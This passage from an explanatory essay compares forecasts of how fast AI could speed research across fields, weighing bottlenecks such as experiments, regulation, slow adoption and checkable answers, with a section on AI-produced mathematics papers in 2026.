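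The allowance for experiments is harder to defend. It assumes that ten times more thinking can replace missing experiments. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, no amount of thinking may be enough. If thinking accounts for half the cost of research and σ is 0.3, unlimited thinking raises research by about 35%. A tenfold rise in research would require a σ of about 0.77.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reasonably answer that thinking can replace more experiments than people expect. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, simulate chemistry and materials, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most useful experiments. The arithmetic of drug approvals supports this, since choosing better candidates would get more out of each trial. The share of experiments that thinking can replace surely differs between fields. A simulation can replace many tests of a new alloy, but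 it can't yet show whether a drug harms one patient in a thousand after five years.

They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not limit it. Even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could add up to a century's worth. Whether it does depends on how the fields are combined, since progress in one may not make up for a lack of it in another. For example, a century of progress in theoretical economics would do little for someone waiting for a cancer drug.

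### The speed of human and organisational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They think people who predict a century of progress in a few years often ignore the organisations, regulations and habits that any invention has to pass through. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI spreads through many areas decades after its invention, largely for safety reasons.

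Kapoor and colleagues treat these delays as open to change. The length of clinical trials, which many people cite in response to predictions of rapid cures, is for them only the starting point. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could change their procedures. The Covid-19 vaccines suggest that such changes can save years when governments want them badly enough.

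Their claim is mostly about how fast people put inventions to use, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse's is about how fast AI produces them. Both could be right for a while, if AI produced many designs that hardly anyone had built. But slow use also slows invention, because engineers learn from making and selling things, and sales pay for research.

If firms adopt AI so slowly that output hardly rises, only the software and hardware terms remain in Davidson and colleagues' condition for an explosion, and the sum in the six-year scenario falls from 1.33 to 1.25. If chip factories also take too long to build, only the software term remains, and the sum falls to about 1. Slow adoption by firms could therefore keep a break in AI from spreading to other fields without stopping it in AI itself.

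### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has almost no physical bottlenecks. A proof needs no laboratory, factory or patients, and a computer can check it. If a break in AI spreads to other fields, it should reach mathematics early, and it has. The clearest sign is the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October.

The size of the change depends on what we count. Mathematicians publish more than 100,000 papers a year, so the October release added less than 1% to that number. It looks like a jump when measured by open problems solved, though it is too early to call it a trend break. Computers remove the work of checking whether a proof is correct, but people will still have to read the proofs, decide which results matter and choose what to ask next.

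The results do little to settle the dispute, because both sides can explain them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics to be among the fastest fields because it can advance by reasoning alone. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check. In their tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

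A break in mathematics also does not spread far to other fields by itself. New algorithms can go straight into software, including AI software, but fusion projects and drug trials are seldom held up by a missing theorem.

### Which fields should move first

Each view implies a different order:

| View | Fields that should move first | Fields that should move later |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | AI software, then chips | Other technology, as AI does more of its research and higher output pays for it |
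| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics, computational biology | Particle physics and drug development |
| Jones and Tonetti | Work that machines already do almost entirely | Work that still needs people, and therefore the economy as a whole |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Work with answers that a computer can check | Work in which regulators, firms and professions must change first |

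Theoretical economics is a good test of what limits AI's spread to other fields, because it needs no laboratory but its results are hard to score. If AI transforms it soon after mathematics, physical bottlenecks were the main obstacle, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. If economics lags far behind, having checkable answers matters more. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is weak evidence for the second possibility.

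Progress in chips provides a test of the economic models. Most of the margin in Davidson and colleagues' six-year scenario comes from hardware, so under that scenario computing power per dollar should start to improve faster than its recent trend well before most other technology does. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even a huge improvement in chips would barely raise total productivity while people still do many essential tasks.

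In medicine, the number of promising drug candidates should rise before the number of approved drugs under almost any of these views, so comparing countries is more useful. If two countries have the same AI models, but new treatments arrive much sooner in the one that changes how it runs trials, then Kapoor and colleagues are right about what determines the pace of progress.
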